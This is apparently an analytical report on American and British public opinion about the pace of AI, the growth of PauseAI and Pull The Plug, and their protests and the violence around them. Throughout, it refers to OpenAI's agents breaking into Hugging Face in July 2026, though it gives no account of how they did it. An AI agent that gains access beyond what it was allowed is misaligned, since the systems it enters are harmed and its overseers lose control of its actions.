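| December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Fox News |
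| January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Pace at which people are taking up AI | About 60% too fast, 6% too slow | Fox News |
| February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Pace of AI's advance, with a "not sure" option | 63% too fast, 2% too slow | Pew Research Center |
| May 2026 | American public | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI is good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | Reuters/Ipsos |
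| September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |

The poll results differ more because of the questions asked than because the incidents made Americans keener on faster AI development. The May 2025 poll offered only two answers, one of which mentioned mistakes, so people who were content with the present pace had to pick a side. AP-NORC offered a middle answer, which 27 percent chose. Some pollsters interviewed registered voters and others all adults, and the sponsor of the 2023 poll favored a particular outcome.

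Pew's question in February was the closest to AP-NORC's in September, and almost the same share of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, 63 percent in Pew's poll and 64 percent in AP-NORC's. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, an option AP-NORC did not offer. Among the rest of Pew's respondents, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and by that measure opinion seems to have softened since. If instead most of the unsure would have chosen "about right" without that option, opinion has hardly moved. The two polls are not enough to determine which is correct, but a large rise is unlikely, since AP-NORC's figure also falls between the 60 and 71 percent that other pollsters had found before July.

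Questions about extinction vary even more. In the 2023 poll, three in four voters thought that AI *could eventually* threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, a third of adults saw a *high risk* of extinction. It is much easier to agree with "could eventually" than with "high risk", so these figures don't show that fear of extinction has halved.

If majorities have supported slowing AI for at least three years, the incidents cannot have created them. This is evidence that the support found in September was not a passing panic. It also suggests that campaigners cannot rely on public opinion alone to slow AI, since companies sped up over the three years after a large majority told pollsters in 2023 that they wanted a slowdown.

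### A three-point rise within sampling error

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who called AI's effect negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. The increase could reflect growing alarm or chance, since each poll questioned a different small sample of the population.

The usual measure of chance variation is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. For a percentage it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share giving the answer and *n* is the number of people. Assuming that the August sample also had 1,277 people, the calculation is:

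- August: √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) = 1.34 points
- September: √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 1.36 points
- Change between them: √(1.34² + 1.36²) = 1.9 points

Statisticians normally treat a change as more than noise only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Here that would be 3.8 points, and the rise was three. If opinion had not changed, two samples of this size would still differ by three points or more about 12 percent of the time.

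The real uncertainty is probably greater, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which reduces precision. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. If weighting increased Ipsos's margin of error by the same proportion, the standard error of the change would be 2.6 points instead of 1.9.

Opinion may still have changed between the two polls, since the figures would also fit a true rise of five or six points. But both polls came after OpenAI's admission of 21 July, so any rise between them would more likely reflect later news, such as the outside investigators' report or Coxon's post, than the break-in itself.

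### Questions repeated in the same words

Pollsters can avoid most problems with question wording by asking the same question every year. Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent said more harm in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The 2025 survey had 3,007 respondents. If the 2026 survey was about as large, the standard error of the change is roughly 1.2 points, so the eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

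The incidents are also unlikely to have caused the rise in negative views of AI. Gallup (2025) ran the previous year's survey in early May, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the new results in late July. If Gallup kept to the same schedule, it finished the new survey before the agents reached Hugging Face. The rise also only returned opinion to where it had been in 2023, before any such incidents had occurred.

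In a second series of polls, opinion of AI worsened sharply before July. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Over those 11 months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). If that rate of about a point a month continued, the share would have risen two or three points between early July and late September without any incident. A poll would have to find a clearly larger rise to show that the break-ins mattered.

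Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) includes survey data from before and after the break-in. The share of Americans confident that AI would act in the public interest was 46 percent in both late 2024 and August 2026, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. Because the surveys were nearly two years apart, it is also possible that overall confidence rose for a while and fell back after July.

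Better evidence may come from two surveys completed shortly before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two rounds of the same core questions, the second of which closed on 19 July, two days before the admission. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged from the year before. Either survey could serve as a baseline if the pollsters repeat their questions.

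Even then, a trend would reflect the combined effects of the break-ins, Coxon's post, the executives' essays and ordinary news about jobs. A survey experiment could separate them. Researchers would give a random half of their sample an account of the Hugging Face attack and the other half an unrelated article, then ask everyone the same question about the pace of AI. Because the groups are random, any difference beyond sampling error would come from the account. If 64 percent of the comparison group answered "too fast", the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect. The result would probably overstate the effect of the real event, because outside an experiment many people never read such an account.

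### Differences by age and party

Younger Americans seem to have turned against AI the most. In the AP-NORC poll, 70 percent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 or over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In Gallup's series, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

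Older people used to be the more cautious group, at least on some questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the May 2025 poll, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials. As late as January 2026, Fox News found voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The incidents may not explain the reversal, because Fox had already found in December that under-30s were keener on careful development and that their worry had risen by 13 points in two years. CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow age. Margins of error are also much wider for a single age group than for a whole sample.

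Worries about jobs may explain the shift among young people better than hacking does. Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent.

Democrats and Republicans differ widely on some questions and very little on others. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. In the October poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Yet majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking, and Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans favoured strict regulation.

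President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans may be following his lead. But Fox News found in January that Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", so some of the gap predates the incidents. The reversal in Rutgers' figures could also have a simpler explanation, since a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. More than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

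### Slowing, pausing and stopping

CBS News' finding that very few people want to stop AI completely supports Amodei's position more than PauseAI's. The campaigners have their own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned. It surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

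Both results can be true, because "stop AI completely" and "pause until it is safe" are very different proposals. Stopping completely could mean giving up the chatbots people already use, indefinitely, while a pause until AI is safe has an end and a reason that few people would object to. Neither question describes MIRI's plan, in which the halt might last for decades. The 2025 poll's sponsor had an interest in the result, so it would be useful for a neutral pollster to repeat it. The poll was also conducted nine months before the break-in, so it cannot show that the incidents made a pause more popular.

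Many people also want both slower AI development and a lead over China, which are hard to achieve together. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June which of the two countries was more advanced in AI. Among men, 31 percent named China and 18 percent America; among women, 41 percent named China and 7 percent America. Trump and Zuckerberg are therefore warning of a Chinese lead when more of the public already believes China is ahead than believes America is. A slowdown by America alone would frustrate people who want to beat China, but a treaty binding both countries might satisfy them, though few respondents can have considered this before they were polled.

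Much of Amodei's plan had public support before he wrote it. Gallup found that majorities supported government regulation, shared rules between companies and testing by independent experts. Most people also preferred working with other countries to working alone, but the question was about allies, so the result is weak evidence of support for a treaty with China.

Many people want AI to slow down for reasons that have little to do with losing control of it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of respondents worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77 percent worried about political chaos and 61 percent about the electricity AI uses (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found in March that people who expected job losses were more likely to want AI restricted, and CBS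 News found the same link in September, after the break-ins. A government could satisfy some of these people by helping displaced workers or limiting data centres, without restricting the training of frontier models.

### Opinion outside the United States

Figures from other countries that appeared alongside the AI Policy Institute poll give a baseline from 2023. The accounting firm KPMG had found that 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and in a separate survey 62 percent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. These surveys asked about regulation in general and predate the incidents, so they don't measure views on the pace of AI development or reactions to the incidents.

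KPMG found a much larger difference in whether people trusted their governments to regulate AI. In China 86 percent were confident, compared with 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. People in China may be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster, so the true gap could be smaller. A treaty would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, and Americans' distrust of government could weaken support for it even among people who want AI to slow down.

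### Preference and salience

Polls on the pace of AI measure which side people take (*preference*), but not how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues (*salience*). A voter can sincerely want AI to slow down without ever writing a letter about it or changing their vote. PauseAI's argument about politicians is mainly about salience, because legislators have little to fear from an opinion that nobody acts on.

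Two polls found high concern about AI, but they are weak evidence that salience was already high, because the pollsters raised the subject and it is easy to agree that a serious-sounding problem is urgent. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40 percent of voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent very urgent. In AP-NORC's September poll, about 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers, and most gave it to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm.

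Gallup's monthly question is a stricter test, because respondents have to name the country's most important problem without a list. *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29 percent named government and poor leadership and 20 percent named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. AI was not among the top four, though 63 percent told Pew that month that it was advancing too quickly. Gallup (2026) asked again on 1–19 July, so that round also closed before OpenAI's admission and can serve as a baseline. If the incidents made AI more salient, more people should name it from the August round onwards. That could happen even if the share who think AI is advancing too quickly did not change.

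Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to reward in the approaching midterm elections. In AP-NORC's poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

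## Did the incidents build a larger movement?

Joining a campaign takes more effort than answering a poll, so the number of people who join is a better sign of how much people care about the issue. PauseAI's volunteer numbers rose sharply in the summer and autumn of 2026, but the largest jump followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, not the Hugging Face break-in. Protests have also grown, though the trend is less clear.

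### How many people signed up

According to PauseAI figures that The Guardian reported in early October, about 100 people a week signed up as volunteers after the Hugging Face incident, twice as many as before. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 signed up. The earlier rate of about 50 a week fits what PauseAI told its supporters in June, that about 200 people a month were applying.

If PauseAI kept gaining 100 volunteers a week for the seven weeks between OpenAI's admission and Coxon's post, the break-in brought it about 350 extra volunteers. The week of Coxon's warning alone brought about 580 more than that weekly rate. These are PauseAI's own numbers, and it had a reason to publicise its growth because it was short of money at the time.

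The Guardian also mentioned a fourfold jump in sign-ups around August and September. If this covers all of both months, about 1,700 people volunteered, and sign-ups after the peak averaged a little under 200 a week. Some of the surge would then have continued after the news that caused it, but the newspaper's wording is too vague to be sure.

A local newspaper gave a much higher number than PauseAI's count of volunteers. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, wrote on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days, but did not specify what they had signed. Adding a name to a petition or a mailing list takes seconds, which could explain the difference.

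### Why Coxon's warning recruited more people than the break-in

Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch, thought Coxon had made the group's argument easy to grasp. "Suddenly the message clicks," he told Foot. This is plausible, because Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that danger is the reason PauseAI exists. The break-in supports the same conclusion only if one makes several further assumptions about future systems, and early reports of it were hard to follow. Readers could also see it as a problem for OpenAI's engineers to fix. Coxon's warning concerned everybody, came from someone who had given up shares to make it, and reached a very large audience.

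Other events in those weeks may have contributed to the peak:

- PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week, and these probably attracted volunteers of their own.
- Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, attributed the public's growing worry to both men.
- Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post.
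- The outside investigators had published their report on the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier, so many readers had only recently learned how serious it was.

The post prompted at least one of the protests, so the two are hard to separate. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's warning. If such protests brought in many of the 681, the peak is partly evidence for PauseAI's theory that a prepared group can gain members from a crisis.

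The break-in may also have made people more receptive to Coxon. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, told the Guardian she had grown more alarmed over the summer, first about the OpenAI agents and then about Coxon's post. She joined a different group, Pull The Plug, and had never taken direct action before. Singling out one event as the cause makes little sense in a case like hers, because Coxon's post might have had less effect without the earlier incident.

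If daily figures showed a jump on 8 and 9 September, before Amodei's essay and perhaps before the protests, that would suggest that Coxon's post was the cause. PauseAI could also ask new volunteers why they joined, although people often remember the latest event better than earlier ones.

### How many people marched

PauseAI UK began with two people. Miller told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, turned up to the first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. At a 2025 protest covered in the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, PauseAI accused Google of breaking promises about testing and openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a PauseAI protest in London that summer drew only a few dozen people.

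On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and other groups marched past the offices of several AI companies around King's Cross in London. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Pull The Plug put attendance at 500 for the whole day, including a discussion after the march.

The next large march took place in San Francisco on Saturday 11 July. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters and then walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, put the number at over 200. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the public did not learn of it until 16 July. The march therefore shows how many people the movement could draw before the incident became public.

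PauseAI UK organised another march in London in November. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of protesters. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* cites the Russian state news agency TASS as reporting about 1,000, most of them young, at what was apparently the same demonstration.

| Date | City | Main organisers | Turnout | Source |
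|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI UK | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug | About 300 | Transformer, PauseAI |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200 | Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Yeni Şafak, Подмосковье сегодня |

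If "hundreds" in November means about 300, the London crowd was no larger than in February, despite the incidents in between. But the February march was a joint effort with Pull The Plug, and PauseAI UK wrote in a review of its year that the two groups had been there in equal numbers, so its own share was at most about 150. A crowd of 300 at the November march, which it organised without Pull The Plug, would be double that, and a crowd of 1,000 would be more than six times as many. However, PauseAI's London crowd had already grown on that scale before the break-in, from a few dozen to perhaps 150 in the eight months before February.

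The sign-ups rose more steeply than the crowds, but the comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI because its volunteers live in many countries and most could not have attended a march in London. If the 681 people who volunteered in the peak week were spread evenly over the 17 countries where it has groups, each country would have gained about 40. Volunteers can also write to legislators or hand out leaflets without marching.

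The tens of thousands in Foot's report are harder to reconcile with the crowd in November. If even 20,000 of them lived in Britain, a march of 1,000 would equal 5 percent of that number. Many people evidently supported the cause enough to give their names but not to spend a Saturday marching. Even the higher estimate of the crowd is small for a London protest.

The movement also grew unevenly between countries. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a srednja.hr article that repeated the Guardian's figures, noted that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia. The closest thing had been complaints the year before about an AI-generated poster for a science-fiction convention.

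### What keeps recruits

A movement's size depends on how many people join and how long they stay. If PauseAI started with 681 recruits and half of those remaining dropped out each month, about 11 would be left after six months. If a tenth dropped out each month, about 360 would be left. PauseAI could therefore gain as much by keeping its September volunteers as by finding hundreds of new ones.

Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer found that applicants with friends among the volunteers were more likely to go, which suggests that personal ties help turn sign-ups into turnout. Someone who finds PauseAI through a viral post may not know any members, and McAdam's evidence implies that such a recruit is less likely to turn up than one who joined with a friend. However, friends may matter less when the risk is low, and a march in London is far less dangerous than Freedom Summer was.

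In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared highly active local chapters of national associations with less active ones to learn how groups keep people involved. The most active chapters combined *mobilising*, which means getting as many people as possible to do something quick, such as signing a petition, with *organising*, which means teaching people to take responsibility, work together and recruit others. A group that only mobilises has to start almost from scratch each time, because the people who signed the last petition have formed no ties to one another.

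PauseAI mobilises people through its emailing tool and organises, in Han's sense, by training local leaders. Organising was difficult in September because it takes a lot of experienced members' time. If one experienced member can look after ten newcomers, a week like Coxon's requires 68 experienced members with no other duties.

The people journalists interviewed fit this research fairly well. Miller and Stewart protested together in 2023, and both were still campaigning three years later. Emma planned her first protest in a group of four that included a former climate protester and someone who knew the anti-nuclear movement. But reporters meet the people who stayed, and nobody has published figures on those who left. The most useful figure PauseAI could release is the share of its September volunteers who were still active at the end of the year.

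Pull The Plug has the same problem more severely. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* described the group as existing more in social media videos than in any formal structure. The group has about 300 members, but one member's speech from a chair at an AI conference in September received 153,000 likes on Instagram.

### Pull The Plug's case for citizens' assemblies

Pull The Plug began around the start of 2026. According to Transformer, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its organisers told the Guardian that most members are between 20 and 40 and that an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports the group. It favours direct action, which PauseAI rejects.

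In *About Us*, Pull The Plug objects to a handful of American companies deciding how everyone else will live with AI, but describes its members as neither "against tech" nor "anti-AI". The group wants the British government to pay for *citizens' assemblies* on AI and, despite its name, does not ask anyone to switch AI off. In these assemblies, ordinary people would hear from experts and reach decisions, much as a jury does, and the government would have to carry them out. If the government refuses, Pull The Plug plans to hold an assembly itself.

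People who disagree about AI can all support this demand, because the assembly settles the disagreement later. An illustrator who wants payment for her work and a programmer who fears extinction only have to agree on who should decide. The February march ended with a small example of the idea. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* describes dozens of people meeting in a church hall in Bloomsbury to work out the movement's strategy.

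Transformer was doubtful, because campaigners on climate and economics have often asked for such assemblies, rarely with much success. A British assembly could decide how British schools or hospitals use AI, but it could not stop a company from training a model in America. At most, it could oblige the British government to seek a treaty on frontier development.

The assembly might also choose something campaigners dislike. Unlike PauseAI, which wants a particular result, Pull The Plug is asking for a procedure with an unpredictable one. Polls suggest that an assembly of ordinary people would want AI to slow down, but after listening to experts for several days, its members might prefer Amodei's plan or decide that jobs and privacy matter more than the risk of extinction.

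### One demand or many grievances

PauseAI's leaders want a movement with one clear demand. Miller told Foot it was easier to meet than climate campaigners' demands because nobody would have to use less energy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can support that. For the February march, PauseAI reduced the demand further, asking only that every AI company's chief executive publicly support pausing in principle if all the other companies paused too and independent auditors verified it.

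Many of the people who came had other concerns. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Other marchers talked about data centres and their water use, and several thought people mostly used AI for trivial things such as making memes. One musician wanted a licensing system that would permit only legitimate uses. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that barely mentioned AI.

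Even the event's name reflected both outlooks. PauseAI first advertised an "AI Safety March", and a later version of its invitation called it the "March Against the Machines". Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists, alongside PauseAI and Pull The Plug, a group called Mad Youth Organise, whose slogan is "Fighting the corporations getting rich while we get sick."

Protests against AI often mix in other causes. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes members of the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, protesting outside Sam Altman's house mainly because he had supported a Republican budget bill, with data centres and jobs as lesser themes. Activists at a United Nations conference on AI protested against Israel's use of the technology in Gaza.

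Lurken told Transformer that campaigners do not have to choose between present harms and future dangers, and that each side has "good points". PauseAI UK considered the march a great success in bringing together two camps that had historically opposed each other. The broader coalition increased turnout in February, when about half the crowd came from a group only a few months old.

It also brought in people who did not follow AI closely. The marchers Transformer asked about that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the American Defense Department, had not been following it. People like them may not have paid much attention to the Hugging Face break-in either. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

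But the two camps disagree about AI's capabilities as well as about priorities. PauseAI's argument depends on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful, while many critics of present-day AI think the companies exaggerate what it can do. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher who blogs as sayyesdono complained that the speakers' talk of a transformative technology was hype and called it "the worst possible popular front". The objection is serious because a speaker who says AI could soon outthink humanity will not reassure people who joined because they think it is overrated, and some of them may conclude that the campaign is advertising for OpenAI.

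PauseAI has a similar problem with potential recruits. When Miller handed out leaflets at Brixton underground station in London after Coxon's warning, he found it easier than ever to start conversations. But the people who stopped wanted to talk about schoolchildren losing the ability to think and colleagues producing sloppy work. Young people were more likely to talk about AI "killing everyone". A campaigner can turn these conversations into sign-ups, but volunteers who joined because of concerns about schools might leave if PauseAI talked only about a treaty.

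### The opponents of data centres

Opposition to data centres has also grown, for reasons that have little to do with rogue agents. Developers plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. The charity did not say how long this took, and joining a supporter list takes less commitment than volunteering.

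The charity's director, Kat Jones, called it "a campaign of nerds". Its supporters study cooling systems and the electricity grid and file freedom of information requests. They object to a particular building, which residents can oppose through the planning system, and they will know whether they have won. Supporters of a pause in frontier training have no comparable target, formal process or clear sign of success.

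Opposition to data centres in the US state of Virginia has united people who agree on little else. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering of nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who feared the buildings would harm their environment and communities and blamed corporate greed. The July march in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, drew a similar number.

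Maxime Fournes of PauseAI welcomes local opposition to data centres because it gives people a "very physical, concrete object of protest". The two causes help each other in the short run, since frontier training requires large data centres and each one that residents block makes computing power a little scarcer. But their aims differ. A company could satisfy many local objectors by building elsewhere, using less water or paying for its own power supply, none of which would slow the training of new models. A pause would disappoint many of these objectors, because existing models and the data centres that run them would stay in use. MIRI's treaty would even require owners to move their chips into large monitored sites.

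A coalition can easily agree on a demand to "slow down" when nobody is offering it concessions. If a government offered strict limits on data centres but no treaty, or a treaty but no protection for artists, some members would want to accept and others would feel abandoned. PauseAI's preference for one demand avoids this problem but attracts fewer people.

Pull The Plug has called a national demonstration in London for 5 December 2026, again titled "March Against The Machines". The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. It lists complaints including misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, pressure on public services and harm to women and minorities. It does not mention extinction, a pause or the Hugging Face attack, although the attack helped bring at least one of the group's members into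 the movement.

According to Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the march will be followed by an open meeting on the results of what the group calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. If the assembly has not asked for a pause, PauseAI's supporters will have to decide how much of the decision they want to leave to ordinary people.

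## Do confrontation and violence help or harm the cause?

Research on other causes suggests that disruptive protest reduces public support for the protesters but can help more moderate groups in the same movement. Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the way a movement's most extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderates. Most of the evidence comes from campaigns about animals and the climate, so applying it to AI takes some care.

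The answer also depends on the tactic. *Lawful protest* includes marches and most hunger strikes. *Civil disobedience* means breaking a law openly and peacefully to make a point, usually expecting arrest. *Violence* here means attacks on people or property. *Direct action* is a looser term for protest that disrupts its target, whether or not it breaks the law.

### Marches, hunger strikes and interruptions

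Most protests against AI companies are lawful and have trouble getting noticed. In 2026 PauseAI US demonstrated at the Capitol in Washington and met congressional staff. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant judged that the protest was well organised and gave those there a sense of solidarity, but attracted little attention from anyone else.

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies, according to Transformer. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michael Trazzi, now of Stop the AI Race, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London and asked Demis Hassabis for the conditional promise his group still seeks. There is no evidence that the fast influenced Hassabis's later openness to the idea. A hunger strike clearly shows commitment, one of Charles Tilly's four signals, but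 does little to show numbers, another of the four.

Pull The Plug prefers to disrupt events. Around the start of October 2026, its members entered a London hotel where a senior Nvidia executive was addressing an industry dinner, according to a Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. They unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the door, then posted a video on Instagram. The activists were addressing people who would watch the video later, and the diners themselves were unlikely to change their minds. Emma, the bartender who filmed it, said she wanted to show others that they could confront executives and "make them feel uncomfortable".

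### Blockades and the jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI went further on 22 February 2025, when its members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, police told them they could continue on the public pavement nearby. When they refused to move, police arrested three.

One was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, who argued at her trial that the danger from AI had made the blockade necessary. American courts generally accept a necessity defence only when the harm is imminent and the defendant had no lawful way to prevent it, so the offer to protest on the pavement cannot have helped her. Stuart Russell testified on her behalf, but in June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse,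 according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

Kaufmyn's lawyer gave a slightly different account of the result in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech. Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, with seven days to serve, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer planned to challenge the order.

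The trial ended a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the jury weighed Kaufmyn's fears without the year's most alarming evidence. That evidence had been in the news for weeks by the time she entered jail on 14 August. She seems to be the first person to have served a sentence for protesting against AI. Newspapers in several countries covered her as the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

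NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quoted David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, who said that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is a little generous to the blockade. Parks's arrest showed what was wrong with the segregation rule because she was protesting the same rule she broke, whereas Kaufmyn broke ordinary trespass laws that almost everybody supports, so we learn nothing about AI from her arrest. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, took the verdict as confirmation that protesters cannot endanger the public to advance their cause.

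Kaufmyn's imprisonment brought Stop AI wide publicity but few visible new supporters. About 20 people attended the press conference on her sentence. She told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to San Francisco's city legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

Other activists were still willing to risk arrest. On 10 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, police arrested students who had occupied the company's lobbying office in Washington. The occupation lasted two hours and ended with the removal of 13 people, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

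Stop AI has also disrupted events held by people who share many of its fears. In February 2025 a protester jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the research on AI safety, and swore at the speaker and the audience. Two months later another protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

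### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. Stop AI said he had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a fellow member who stopped him from buying weapons. The group denounced him and said it had also warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing five months later, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

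On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had belonged to PauseAI's public chat server for two years and had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had also joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When he learned it would, he stopped posting.

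Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI called such violence contrary to its objectives and, more importantly, "morally wrong".

The Guardian listed several other attacks. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for data centres. Far-left or anarchist groups concerned about AI and the climate had claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. In September 2026 vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti reading "burn the data centers". Mila was an odd target because its founder, Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists calling for limits on AI.

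The attack on Altman's home came three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's incidents cannot explain it. Some critics blame the campaigners' warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the campaigners, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause or regulation. He fears that ignoring people's concerns will drive more of them to extremes, as happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machinery in the early nineteenth century.

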